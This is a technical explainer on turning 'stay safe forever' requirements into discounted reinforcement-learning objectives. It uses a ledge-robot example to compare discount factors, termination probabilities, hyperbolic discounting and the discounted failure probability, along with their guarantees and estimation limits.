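# Formulating infinite-horizon safety constraints in discounted reinforcement learning

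## Background: discounted decision problems and the requirement to stay safe forever

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a large total reward. Much of the theory rests on the discounted version, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. An infinite-horizon safety constraint, by contrast, requires the agent to avoid certain states, such as a collision or a fall, at every future time. To make a discounted algorithm respect such a constraint, a designer has to restate it as rewards, costs or values that the algorithm can compute, and the restated version may permit behavior that the original forbade.

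### A robot on a ledge

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a robot carries parcels along a ledge. It can be in one of three states, which are on the ledge, tipping over the rim, or on the ground below. On the ledge it has two actions. The inner track earns a reward of 0.5 per step and never makes the robot tip. The outer track is quicker and earns 1 per step, but each step has a 1% chance of making the robot tip. Whatever a tipping robot does, it is on the ground one step later and stays there. It earns nothing from the moment it tips.

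A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards with weights that shrink over time. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the discounted return of a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted return from each state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this bound the effective horizon because it is proportional to the number of steps in which a reward loses half its weight, which is about 69 when γ = 0.99.

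Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the robot that always takes the outer track it reads

V(ledge) = 1 + γ[0.99 V(ledge) + 0.01 V(tipping)],

and since V(tipping) = 0, the solution is V(ledge) = 1/(1 − 0.99γ). The inner track gives 0.5/(1 − γ). For the best policy, the Bellman equation has a maximum over actions on its right-hand side, so here the robot simply takes the track with the larger value. At γ = 0.9 the outer track wins by 9.2 to 5. At γ = 0.99 it still wins, by 50.3 to 50, and at γ = 0.999 it loses by 91 to 500. The switch comes at about γ = 0.9901. Below that, the policy with the highest discounted return is one that will sooner or later throw the robot off the ledge.

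### Why the algorithms need γ below 1

Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by starting from any guess at the values, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new guess. It works because the update is a contraction, which means that it shrinks the largest difference between any two value functions by a fixed factor below 1. To see why, suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. When both are updated, the reward terms for each action cancel in the difference, leaving γ times an average of differences, none larger than d. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, so the new guesses differ by at most γd.

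It follows that there is only one solution, since two solutions at distance d would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which is possible only if d = 0. The error after k rounds is also at most γ^k times the initial error, so, as Chen and colleagues show, 1/(1−γ) rounds suffice up to a logarithmic factor, however many states there are. In the ledge problem with γ = 0.9, fifty rounds starting from a guess of zero bring V(ledge) within 0.03 of its true value.

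Unlike value iteration, Q-learning does not need the transition probabilities. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each observed step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a Monte Carlo approximation of the Bellman contraction, in which the average update moves the estimates towards the unique solution while the noise of single samples cancels out over time. Convergence requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often and the size of its corrections to shrink at a suitable rate.

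The argument fails at γ = 1 because multiplying by 1 does not shrink differences. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) recover a contraction for the undiscounted problem of maximising the probability of reaching a target. They weight each difference by the expected time until the run ends. Their proof covers decision problems in which the agent cannot put off the end forever. The ledge robot can put it off forever by keeping to the inner track, as can any agent that is able to stay safe by carrying on. Applying the proof to such a problem first requires collapsing each region where the agent can stay indefinitely into a single state.

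### Failure, and states that are already lost

The failure set contains the states the agent must never enter. For the robot, the only such state is the ground. The failure time τ is the first step at which the agent is in the failure set, or ∞ if there is no such step, so "safe forever" means τ = ∞.

The tipping robot is not in the failure set, but no action can keep it out. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) handles such states with viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must remain within limits. The safe set, or viability kernel, contains the states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. In the ledge problem, it contains only the ledge. A rule such as "never step onto the ground" applies too late, because it forbids every action in the tipping state. The workable rule is never to leave the safe set, which restricts the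 robot's choice of track two steps before the fall. A heavier or faster machine has to be restricted even earlier, as a car at speed becomes unable to avoid a wall well before it touches it.

The ledge example is simple because tipping always ends in a fall. If the robot could catch itself half the time, whether tipping belonged to the safe set would depend on how we define "avoid".

### Three readings of "safe forever"

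Worst-case safety requires that no disturbance the designer considers possible, such as a gust or an adversary's push, can cause a failure. It depends only on which disturbances are possible, not on their probabilities. Almost-sure safety requires that the probability of ever failing be zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines its safe set this way and contrasts it with the worst-case guarantees of robust control. A chance constraint requires only that the probability of ever failing be at most a stated δ, such as 0.05.

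With finitely many states, worst-case and almost-sure safety coincide as long as "possible" means "has positive probability". This is because any possible failure is reached through a finite chain of transitions that each have positive probability, so the failure has positive probability too. The two can differ when disturbances vary continuously, since one exact gust strength can be possible and still have probability zero, or when the designer guards against events that the probability model leaves out.

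Over a limited time, a chance constraint is lenient because it allows some risk of failure at every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers chance constraints, almost-sure constraints and budgets on expected cost, all for episodes of a fixed length H. The hazard is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. The chance of failing within H steps is at most H times the largest hazard, so a policy keeps its total chance of failure within a limit δ if its hazard never exceeds δ/H. For δ = 0.05 and H = 1000, that allows a hazard of 0.00005 per step.

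As H grows, the allowance shrinks towards zero, and when there is no last step, no constant hazard above zero is low enough. An agent with constant hazard h survives n steps with probability (1−h)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. On the outer track, the robot has a 37% chance of lasting a hundred steps and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand. If the hazard were one in a million per step and the robot took ten steps a second, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 28 hours and about a 0.003% chance of lasting twelve days. Over infinite time, the robot falls with probability one at either hazard level, so it cannot meet the chance constraint for any δ below 1.

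The hazard therefore has to fall to zero quickly. If every hazard is below 1, the probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. Hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on tend to zero, but the chance of surviving n such steps is 1/(n+1), so failure is still certain. A chance constraint with δ = 0.05 allows a policy that takes the outer track five times and the inner track from then on, since its total failure probability is 4.9%.

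A limit on risk per step is thus a much weaker requirement than a limit on risk per lifetime, although both are often written δ. *Viability of Future Actions*, for instance, calls a policy "δ-safe" if it gives each action leading out of the safe set a probability of at most δ whenever that action is available. A robot that took the outer track with probability 0.001 at every step would meet this definition for δ = 0.001, but it would eventually fall.

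### Surviving with some probability requires a place of certain safety

In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study a system whose next state depends continuously on its current state and on a random disturbance that is independent from step to step. There are no actions to choose, as when a robot's policy is already fixed. The system must stay in a closed and bounded region, and every disturbance in a known set has some chance of occurring, at least approximately. They prove that if the system has a positive probability of staying in the region forever from even one starting state, then the region contains a smaller set that no disturbance in the known set can push the system out of.

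The proof starts with the states where the probability of surviving forever is highest, denoted m. The survival probability of a state is the average of its successors' survival probabilities. None of these exceeds m, so if their average is m, almost all of them must equal m. The system therefore moves from one best state to another with probability one, forever, so m equals 1. No single disturbance can push the system out of the set of best states, because slightly different disturbances would also push it out, and together they would have positive probability, contradicting the fact that the system stays in the set with probability one.

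Under these conditions, the three readings are more closely related than they appear. A chance constraint can be satisfied from some state only if there is a set of states that is safe in the worst case. Wu and colleagues use this in their certification method, which first finds such a set and then bounds from below the probability of reaching it before anything goes wrong. For systems whose actions are still to be chosen, *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) likewise finds that staying inside a set forever with non-zero probability requires the set to contain an "attractor". These results depend on the region being bounded. On an endless plateau, a robot that drifts steadily away from the rim can have a good chance of never falling, although no spot is perfectly safe.

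Infinite-horizon safety is therefore sensitive to small modelling errors. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, take a process that can stay in a region forever and add, at each step, a tiny chance of a jump that may land outside. The change to each step can be arbitrarily small, yet the probability of staying forever drops to zero from every state, including those where it was 1. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the policy most likely to stay safe after an equally small change is certain to fail in the original problem. They conclude that no learning algorithm can bound, from the size of the problem and the desired accuracy alone, how many of its proposed policies will be far from the safest. The difficulty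 is that a transition with a one-in-a-million chance will probably not appear in the first thousand trials.

### Where discounting and "never" collide

A discounted sum weights an event at step t by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a fall at step 1,000 counts about 0.00004 times as much as a fall now, whereas a requirement never to fall rules out both equally.

Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of rewards compensates for discounting in general. Suppose the reward function, which may have a memory of the past, and a γ below 1 are chosen without knowing the transition probabilities. Then there are transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest discounted reward is not the one most likely to meet the requirement. Their proof is for reaching a goal, and they note that it carries over to safety with easy changes. One route reaches the goal with certainty but very slowly, another reaches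 it quickly with a probability just under 1, and discounting favours the quick one. Long-run average reward, which weights every step equally, expresses safety correctly. With a reward of 1 per step before failure and 0 after it, the expected average is the probability of never failing. But this objective is also sensitive to small errors, and it has no γ to produce a contraction.

Without a discount, the Bellman equation can fail to determine the probability of surviving forever. Let u(s) be that probability from state s. It is zero in the failure set, and elsewhere it equals the expected u of the next state. For the robot on the inner track, the equation becomes u(ledge) = u(ledge), which every number satisfies. Tkachev and Abate show that such non-uniqueness is typical. For continuous dynamics on a closed and bounded region, the equation has a unique solution only if the probability of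 surviving forever is zero from every state.

A γ below 1, which can also be read as a probability of 1−γ that the episode ends after each step, restores a unique solution and the algorithms that depend on it. Since γ^τ is above zero for every finite τ, a discounted measure of failure is zero only if the agent never fails, as Massiani and colleagues prove for deterministic systems in *Safe Value Functions*. Discounting distorts the safety requirement when the tolerance is above zero, whether that tolerance is a cost budget, a finite penalty or a threshold on a value, because a late failure then uses up less of it than an early one.

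## The discount factor as a probability that the episode ends

Suppose that after every step of the ledge robot's run someone spins a wheel, which stops the count of rewards with probability 1−γ. The robot cannot see the wheel, and nothing it does affects the result. The last step that counts is the geometric horizon T. For T to equal t, the wheel must let the count go on t times and then stop it, so

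P(T = t) = (1−γ)γ^t and P(T ≥ t) = γ^t.

Now add up the rewards without any discount, but only as far as T. To compute the expected total, write it as a sum over all steps, with a switch 1{T ≥ t} that equals 1 if step t counts and 0 if it does not:

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] = E[Σ 1{T ≥ t} r_t] = Σ P(T ≥ t) E[r_t] = Σ γ^t E[r_t].

The second equality holds because the wheel is independent of the robot, so the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Bounded rewards allow the infinite sum and the expectation to be swapped. The right-hand side is the expected discounted return. The two totals are equal for every policy, so the same policy is best for both. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the matching equality for the Q-value of every state and action.

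One can also look at the reward on the last counted step alone. Its expected value, E[r_T], is the discounted return multiplied by 1−γ.

Under this interpretation, the γ that multiplies the next state's value in the Bellman equation is the probability that the episode continues for another step. This probability is the same at every step, so a robot that has reached step 500 has the same expected number of steps left as it had at the start. A state's value therefore does not need to depend on the time step.

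### How long the count lasts

If the reward is 1 at every step, the identity implies that the mean number of counted steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

| γ | Mean number of counted steps | Median | Chance of reaching step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 37% |

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is thus only the mean episode length, and at each of these values of γ, a little over a third of episodes last longer.

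Designers often choose γ for other reasons, such as stable learning, and the episode length it implies can be unrealistic. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 implies that the robot's episodes last ten seconds on average. A mean of ten hours, to match a ten-hour shift, would require a γ of about 0.9999972, and most episodes would still end before the shift did. A 95% chance of reaching the end of the shift requires a γ of about 0.99999986.

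### Shapley's games

The use of a stopping probability goes back at least to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). Two players choose moves at the same time, one pays the other an amount that depends on the state and the moves, and play passes to a new state or stops. As Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, every pair of moves in every state has a positive probability of stopping the game, which takes the place of a discount factor. If the smallest such probability is s and no single payment exceeds M, the expected total cannot exceed M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s. The update of the values is also a contraction with factor 1−s, because the probability of continuing is at most 1−s. Setting s = 1−γ gives the bound M/(1−γ) and the contraction factor γ of discounted reinforcement learning.

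In *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, Hoffman and Karp later studied the games without assuming that play terminates. Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* covers the version with a single decision-maker and a geometric horizon independent of the process.

### Imagined endings, real endings and time limits

The episode's ending is imagined and is used to weight rewards. After it, the robot is still on the ledge carrying parcels, and it can still fall.

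In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) study episodes that can actually end early because an outside observer can stop the agent, as when an uncomfortable passenger takes over from a self-driving car. Each action adds to a running total of costs that the agent cannot see, and the probability of a stop rises with the total. After a stop, the agent receives no further reward. If all the costs are zero, the probability of a stop is the same value p at every step, and the problem is equivalent to one with a discount factor of 1−p. (The paper gives the discount factor as p, apparently by mistake.) In general, p depends on the whole history, so the agent has to include an estimate of the accumulated cost in its state. Their practical algorithm discounts each step according to the estimated probability of a stop.

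The probabilities of surviving real and imagined endings multiply. If a run has a constant probability h of really ending at each step, a reward t steps ahead arrives with probability (1−h)^t and is weighted by γ^t, so the combined factor per step is γ(1−h). In the ledge problem, the outer track is worth 1/(1 − 0.99γ), the same as a perfectly safe track that pays 1 per step under a discount factor of 0.99γ. At γ = 0.99, the combined factor is 0.9801, and the robot collects an average of about 50 rewards before a real or imagined ending, compared with 100 on a perfectly safe track.

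Treating the discount factor as a termination probability makes it easy to count one risk twice. A designer might set γ = 0.99 to represent a 1% chance of breakdown per step, then train the robot in a simulator where it also breaks down with 1% probability at each step. The resulting policy is right for a breakdown risk of 1.99% per step.

In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot learns routes across a grid in training episodes that stop at the goal or after a fixed number of steps, usually 3,000. This time limit is longer than any optimal route. It is there to get the robot out of loops and restart it from the beginning. It isn't meant to weight outcomes or to represent how long the robot will operate in use.

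A learning algorithm has to treat the two kinds of stop differently. After a real ending nothing follows, so Q-learning should move its estimate towards the last reward alone. At a time limit the robot could have gone on, so the update should still include γ times the estimate at the state it had reached. For a robot that always keeps to the inner track, with γ = 0.99 and a true value of 50, the target for the final step before the limit should be 0.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 50. Treating the limit as a real ending would reduce that target to 0.5.

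Treating a time limit as a true termination can make an algorithm underestimate risk. If an episode reaches its time limit while the robot is tipping, the data contain no fall, and the algorithm will learn from that episode that tipping is harmless.

### When the chance of ending depends on state and action

Shapley's stopping probabilities varied with the state and the moves, and a discount factor can do the same. If γ(s, a) is the probability that the episode continues after action a in state s, the reward at step t is weighted by the product of the factors from the earlier steps, and the Bellman equation uses γ(s, a) in place of γ. The update remains a contraction as long as the largest of these factors is below 1. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) multiply an ordinary γ by a second number between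 0 and 1, which falls when the agent violates a limit. The product never exceeds γ, so the update is still a contraction. They caution that this kind of ending is an event in the model and should not be confused with physical failure. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Discount Factors and Random Horizon*, Ilhuicatzi-Roldán, Cruz-Suárez and Chávez-Rodríguez (2017) derive optimality equations for discounts that also change over time.

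T is no longer independent of the agent, because where the agent goes now affects how long its rewards count. Suppose the outer track wears out the motor, so that each step there has an additional 5% chance of ending the robot's shift harmlessly. With γ = 0.95 everywhere else, the outer track's value drops from 16.8 to 9.4, and the inner track, worth 10, becomes the better choice. The robot now avoids the rim, but only because of the motor wear, as the chance of tipping has not changed. If the rewards were negative, such as a penalty for the energy used at each step, an agent could gain by seeking out states where its rewards are likely to stop counting.

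In some states, play may have no chance of stopping. Gimbert and Zielonka prove in *Perfect Information Stochastic Priority Games* that stopping games and discounted games still give equal payoffs for every pair of strategies if the discounted payoff includes a second term. This term rewards what happens in the limit when play settles among states where it cannot stop. Its weight is the product of all the continuation probabilities, which is zero whenever a run keeps returning to states with a chance of stopping. Removing the discount from the inner track alone would therefore give weight to what happens after infinitely many steps, but the track's Bellman equation would again not determine a unique value.

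### When nobody knows the hazard

A constant γ corresponds to a hazard that is both constant and known. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked how one should discount a future reward when the hazard is uncertain. The calculation is easiest in continuous time, where a hazard rate λ gives a survival probability of e^(−λt), so that λ = −ln γ. With a probability density p(λ) over the possible rates, the chance of surviving to time t is an average of exponentials. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out Sozou's main case, in which p(λ) is itself exponential with mean k:

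∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

This is hyperbolic discounting, which falls much more slowly than exponential discounting at long delays. With k = 0.05, the chance of surviving to step 1,000 is about 2%. If the hazard rate were known to be 0.05, that chance would be about 2 × 10⁻²².

The gap arises because survival is evidence about the hazard. Suppose a robot's hazard is either 1% or 10% per step, with equal probability. If the robot is still running after 50 steps, the probability that its hazard is 10% has dropped below 1%. The expected hazard therefore falls as the run continues, so each later step should be discounted less relative to the one before it. Even so, 1/(1 + kt) tends to zero. Under an uncertain but constant hazard, the chance of surviving forever equals the probability that the hazard is zero, so a designer who wants to meet a chance constraint with δ = 0.05 must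 be at least 95% sure that the hazard is zero.

Hyperbolic discounting causes two problems for the algorithms. The weights 1/(1 + kt) have no finite sum, so a reward of 1 per step forever has infinite value. Fedus and colleagues therefore consider only episodes that keep the values finite. The contraction property is also lost, because no number below 1 bounds the discount factor from one step to the next at every step. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that this factor rises towards 1. For k = 1, it is 1/2 at the first step and 10/11 at the tenth.

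Fedus and colleagues avoid this problem by using the fact that a hyperbolic discount is a weighted average of exponential ones. They train Q-values for several values of γ at once, each with its own contraction, and average them. They tested this on a task where the agent chooses among several paths, longer paths have larger rewards, and the hazard rate is sampled anew for each episode. When the agent's assumptions about the hazard were correct, the averaged values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for the single discount factors they tried. When they drew the hazard from a uniform distribution instead, the advantage nearly disappeared, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

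Averaging gives correct values for any fixed policy, but it does not by itself find the best policy. The relative weights of later steps change during the run, so the best action in a state can depend on the time. Moghimi and colleagues therefore criticize the earlier method for using one rule throughout. For infinite horizons, they use the general discount up to a planning horizon, then switch to an exponential discount and bound the resulting error.

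### Harm after the last counted step

A safety requirement discounted by γ excludes any harm after T, the random time at which the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, nearly every episode ends before step 1,000, so a fall at that step adds almost nothing to the discounted failure probability.

Treating 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at each step is reasonable if the episode really does end at that rate and the ending removes the danger. For example, a robot working on a ledge might finish its shift at a random time and be moved somewhere safe. If the robot instead stops earning reward but stays on the ledge, the safety constraint leaves out falls that happen afterwards.

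Georgiev and colleagues argue that in robotics discounting is a dangerous departure from the true cost of a plan, meaning physical quantities such as time or energy. In their example, a robot starts at state 0 in a row of six states, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. It can move one state left or right, except that moving left from 0 leaves it where it is. Each move costs one more than the number of the current state. Going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, with no further cost after that. Moving left from 0 forever costs 1 per move, so its true cost is infinite.

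With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the wall has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the journey has a discounted cost of about 11.4, so the best discounted plan is to stay at the wall and never reach the goal. If the discount factor is read as a probability, there is a 0.1 chance after each move that costs stop being counted. The robot therefore expects ten moves at the wall to count, and it incurs no further cost for leaving the journey unfinished. The ledge robot makes the same kind of trade-off when it takes the outer track at γ = 0.9.

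Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully chosen discount factor can avoid the trap, and in this example any value above about 0.917 does. But the safe value depends on the problem. If the row has eleven states instead of six, with costs that follow the same rule, the discount factor has to exceed about 0.979. They prefer undiscounted costs that stop at the goal, which keeps the total finite for any plan that gets there. This doesn't work for a robot that has to stay on a ledge forever, because it has no goal where the costs would stop.

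## The discounted probability of failure

A robot that has to stay on a ledge forever has no goal where its costs would stop, but a designer can directly discount the failure it must avoid. Let F(s) be the expected value of γ^τ when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy, where τ is the failure time. A run that fails at step t contributes γ^t, and a run that never fails contributes 0.

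In the failure set τ = 0, so F = 1. Anywhere else, the failure time is one step more than it would be if counted from the next state s′, which multiplies γ^τ by one extra factor of γ. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation for F:

F(s) = 1 if s is in the failure set, and F(s) = γ E[F(s′)] otherwise.

This is the equation for an ordinary discounted return with a single reward of 1 on entering the failure set. The update is a contraction with factor γ, for the same reason as before, so the equation has only one bounded solution, and standard algorithms such as Q-learning can estimate it.

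In the ledge problem, F(tipping) = γ, because a tipping robot is on the ground one step later. If the robot always takes the outer track, then F(ledge) = γ[0.99 F(ledge) + 0.01γ], which gives F(ledge) = 0.01γ²/(1 − 0.99γ). This is about 0.07 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.99. If the robot always takes the inner track, the equation is F(ledge) = γF(ledge). Discounting makes zero the only solution, whereas any number would satisfy the equation if γ were 1.

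### Failing before the episode ends

F is also the probability that the agent fails no later than the geometric horizon T. Since T is independent of the agent and P(T ≥ t) = γ^t,

P(τ ≤ T) = Σ P(τ = t) P(T ≥ t) = Σ P(τ = t) γ^t = E[γ^τ] = F.

At γ = 0.99, then, a robot on the outer track has a 49% chance of hitting the ground before the episode's imagined end, which comes after an average of 100 counted steps.

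Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, use the complementary quantity S = P(τ > T) = 1 − F, the probability of still being safe when the episode ends. Substituting F = 1 − S into the Bellman equation gives their version of it:

S(s) = 0 in the failure set, and S(s) = (1−γ) + γ E[S(s′)] otherwise.

The term 1−γ is the probability that the episode ends at the current step, in which case the agent has completed it safely. In this setting, the agent trains on many related tasks and then has to adapt to a new one, so it does not know exactly which dynamics or limits it faces. The state therefore combines the physical state with the agent's beliefs about the task. For example, the same position on the ledge can be safe for a robot that knows where the rim is but unsafe for one that does not.

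The two forms carry the same information, but starting an algorithm with estimates of zero treats every state as safe under F and as certain to fail under S. The estimates of F then rise as information about failures spreads backwards from the failure set. With S, a perfectly safe state has an estimate of only 1 − γ^k after k rounds of value iteration, so at γ = 0.99 it takes 459 rounds to reach 0.99.

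### A chance constraint averaged over episode lengths

A designer who does not know how long an episode will last might ask for a low failure probability on average over the possible lengths. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, take the probability of staying safe up to step h, weight it by (1−γ)γ^h, and require the weighted average over all h to be at least 1−δ. They prove that this problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping an expected cost within a budget.

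For the proof, they split the failure set into an entry state and a resting state. An agent that fails spends one step in the entry state, where it pays a cost of 1, and then stays in the resting state forever at no further cost. Each run pays at most once, so the probability of having failed by step h equals the expected total cost up to step h. If c_t is the cost at step t, averaging over h gives

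(1−γ) Σ_h γ^h E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_h] = Σ_t γ^t E[c_t].

This is the earlier equality between an undiscounted total up to T and a discounted total, with costs in place of rewards. The right-hand side is F, so the averaged chance constraint is simply F ≤ δ at the start. The single payment is essential, since a cost that accumulated for as long as the agent lay on the ground would not add up to a probability. (The paper's definition of a run of length h stops one step earlier than its proof assumes. Taken literally, the definition would replace F with γF, a difference of 1% at γ = 0.99.)

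### What F = 0 guarantees

For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, F is zero exactly when the probability of ever failing is zero, so the constraint F = 0 is equivalent to almost-sure safety. The term γ^τ is positive when τ is finite and zero when τ is infinite. Its average F is therefore positive if failure has positive probability and zero otherwise. This argument requires no assumption about the dynamics, so the result of Massiani and colleagues holds beyond deterministic systems.

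The result extends from checking a policy to finding one. Let F\*(s) be the smallest F that any policy achieves from s. Outside the failure set, it satisfies F\*(s) = γ min E[F\*(s′)], with the minimum taken over actions. If there are finitely many states and actions, some policy attains the minimum everywhere, so F\* is zero on the safe set and positive elsewhere. An agent that starts in the safe set and takes only actions with E[F\*(s′)] = 0 never leaves it. With infinitely many actions, F\* can be zero outside the safe set too. Suppose an agent's only choice is a number n, and it fails n steps later. Then F is γ^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the infimum is zero even though every choice ends in failure.

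Knowing which transitions are possible is enough to find the zeros exactly. If value iteration starts from zero outside the failure set, a state's estimate is positive after k rounds exactly when every policy has a positive probability of failure within k steps. Once a round makes no new state's estimate positive, no later round will, so the number of rounds needed is at most the number of states. This calculation does not depend on the size of γ.

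*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar equivalence for a desirable event, reaching a base set without breaking a constraint on the way. For a fixed policy, the discounted and undiscounted values are positive in the same states. A positive value means only that success is possible. For failure, the useful value is zero, which means the policy is certain to avoid it.

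### What a small positive F leaves open

When F is above zero, it understates the probability of ever failing, unless every run that fails does so at step 0. F equals that probability multiplied by the average of γ^τ over the runs that fail, so the size of the gap depends on when the failures occur.

With γ = 0.99, the robot that uses the outer track five times and the inner track from then on has a 4.9% chance of ever falling and an F of 0.047. These values are close because any fall happens early. An agent that has a 0.0005 probability of failing at each step also has an F of 0.047, but it is certain to fail eventually.

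The figure for the second agent comes from solving the Bellman equation with a constant hazard h. From any state outside the failure set, the agent fails at the next step with probability h and otherwise faces the same prospects again, so F = γ[h + (1−h)F], or

F = γh / (1 − γ(1−h)).

At each step, the agent fails with probability h, and discounting acts as an imagined ending with probability 1−γ. F is roughly the probability that the failure comes first, h/(h + 1 − γ). With h = 0.001, F is about 0.09 at γ = 0.99, 0.50 at γ = 0.999 and 0.91 at γ = 0.9999, even though the same agent eventually fails with probability 1 in all three cases. F exceeds 0.99 for this agent only when γ exceeds about 0.99999.

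By this formula, the constraint of Wagener and colleagues allows any constant hazard up to about 0.00053 per step when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. An agent at that limit has a 41% chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy fails at the next step with probability 1% and is safe afterwards, while another is certain to fail at step 1,000. At γ = 0.99 their F values are 0.0099 and 0.00004, so an agent that minimises F chooses the second policy. It chooses the first, safer policy only when γ is above about 0.9954.

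Li and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, S tends to the probability of staying safe forever as γ tends to 1, so F tends to the probability of ever failing. How close γ must be to 1 depends on how late the policy's failures come, which the designer usually does not know. No single γ below 1 is close enough for all policies, since a policy certain to fail at step n has F = γ^n, which approaches 0 as n grows.

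### A guarantee for a limited time

A small F does limit the chance of failing within a fixed number of steps H. If the agent fails by step H, then γ^τ is at least γ^H. The average of γ^τ is therefore at least γ^H times the probability of failing by H, and rearranging gives

P(τ ≤ H) ≤ F/γ^H.

Suppose a designer wants at most a 1% chance of failure in 1,000 steps. For this bound to guarantee that, F must be at most 0.01 × γ^1000, which is about 0.0037 at γ = 0.999 and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.99. If the designer instead uses 0.01 as the threshold on F, the bound guarantees only that the chance of failure in 1,000 steps is at most 2.7% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, the bound on that probability is over 200, so it guarantees nothing.

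No better bound is possible from F alone, because a policy that fails at exactly step H with some probability, and otherwise never, meets it with equality. But the thresholds are stricter than necessary for policies whose risk is spread over time. A policy with a constant hazard of about 0.00001 per step has a 1% chance of failure in 1,000 steps, which meets the requirement, but its F at γ = 0.999 is 0.0099, above the limit of 0.0037. At γ = 0.99, a constant hazard would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁹ to pass, about 2,300 times lower than the requirement calls for.

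Raising γ further can loosen the bound. At γ = 0.9999, the acceptable policy with hazard 0.00001 has an F of 0.091, because F now includes many failures after step 1,000. The bound on its failure probability over 1,000 steps is 10%, compared with 2.7% at γ = 0.999. For a small constant hazard, the bound is tightest at γ = 1 − 1/H, where the effective horizon equals the period the designer cares about. Even then, the bound overstates the risk by a factor of about 2.7.

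### Estimating very small values

These thresholds assume that F is known exactly. If an estimate of F violates the Bellman equation by at most ε in every state, then by the contraction property its error can be as large as ε/(1−γ). To keep this error below the thresholds, ε has to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at γ = 0.999 and 4 × 10⁻⁹ at γ = 0.99. Training a neural network on squared errors does little to enforce such precision, because predicting zero for a state whose F is 10⁻⁶ gives a squared error of only 10⁻¹².

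Testing F also takes many steps. To conclude with 95% confidence that F is below the threshold, an engineer needs about 810 episodes without a failure at γ = 0.999, each ending at the random horizon T, or roughly 810,000 steps in total. At γ = 0.99 the episodes are shorter, but the engineer needs about 7 million of them, or 700 million steps. Testing the original requirement directly takes only 299 runs of 1,000 steps without a failure, or 299,000 steps. F is therefore a poor tool for certifying a finished policy, but its recursion gives a value for every state and action, which an agent can consult before it acts.

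Wagener and colleagues work out how errors affect an agent that does this. Their algorithm estimates F for a proposed action and for a backup policy, and lets the backup act if the proposal's estimate is higher by more than a tolerance η. They compare the two because a fixed limit on F would keep triggering the backup even in states where it is useless. They prove that the supervised agent's F exceeds the backup's estimated F by at most (σ + η)/(1−γ), where σ is zero if the estimates are exact and at most (1+γ)ε if they are within ε of the true values. At γ = 0.999, a tolerance of only 0.00001 can add 0.01 to F, more than the 0.0037 that the 1,000-step requirement allows.

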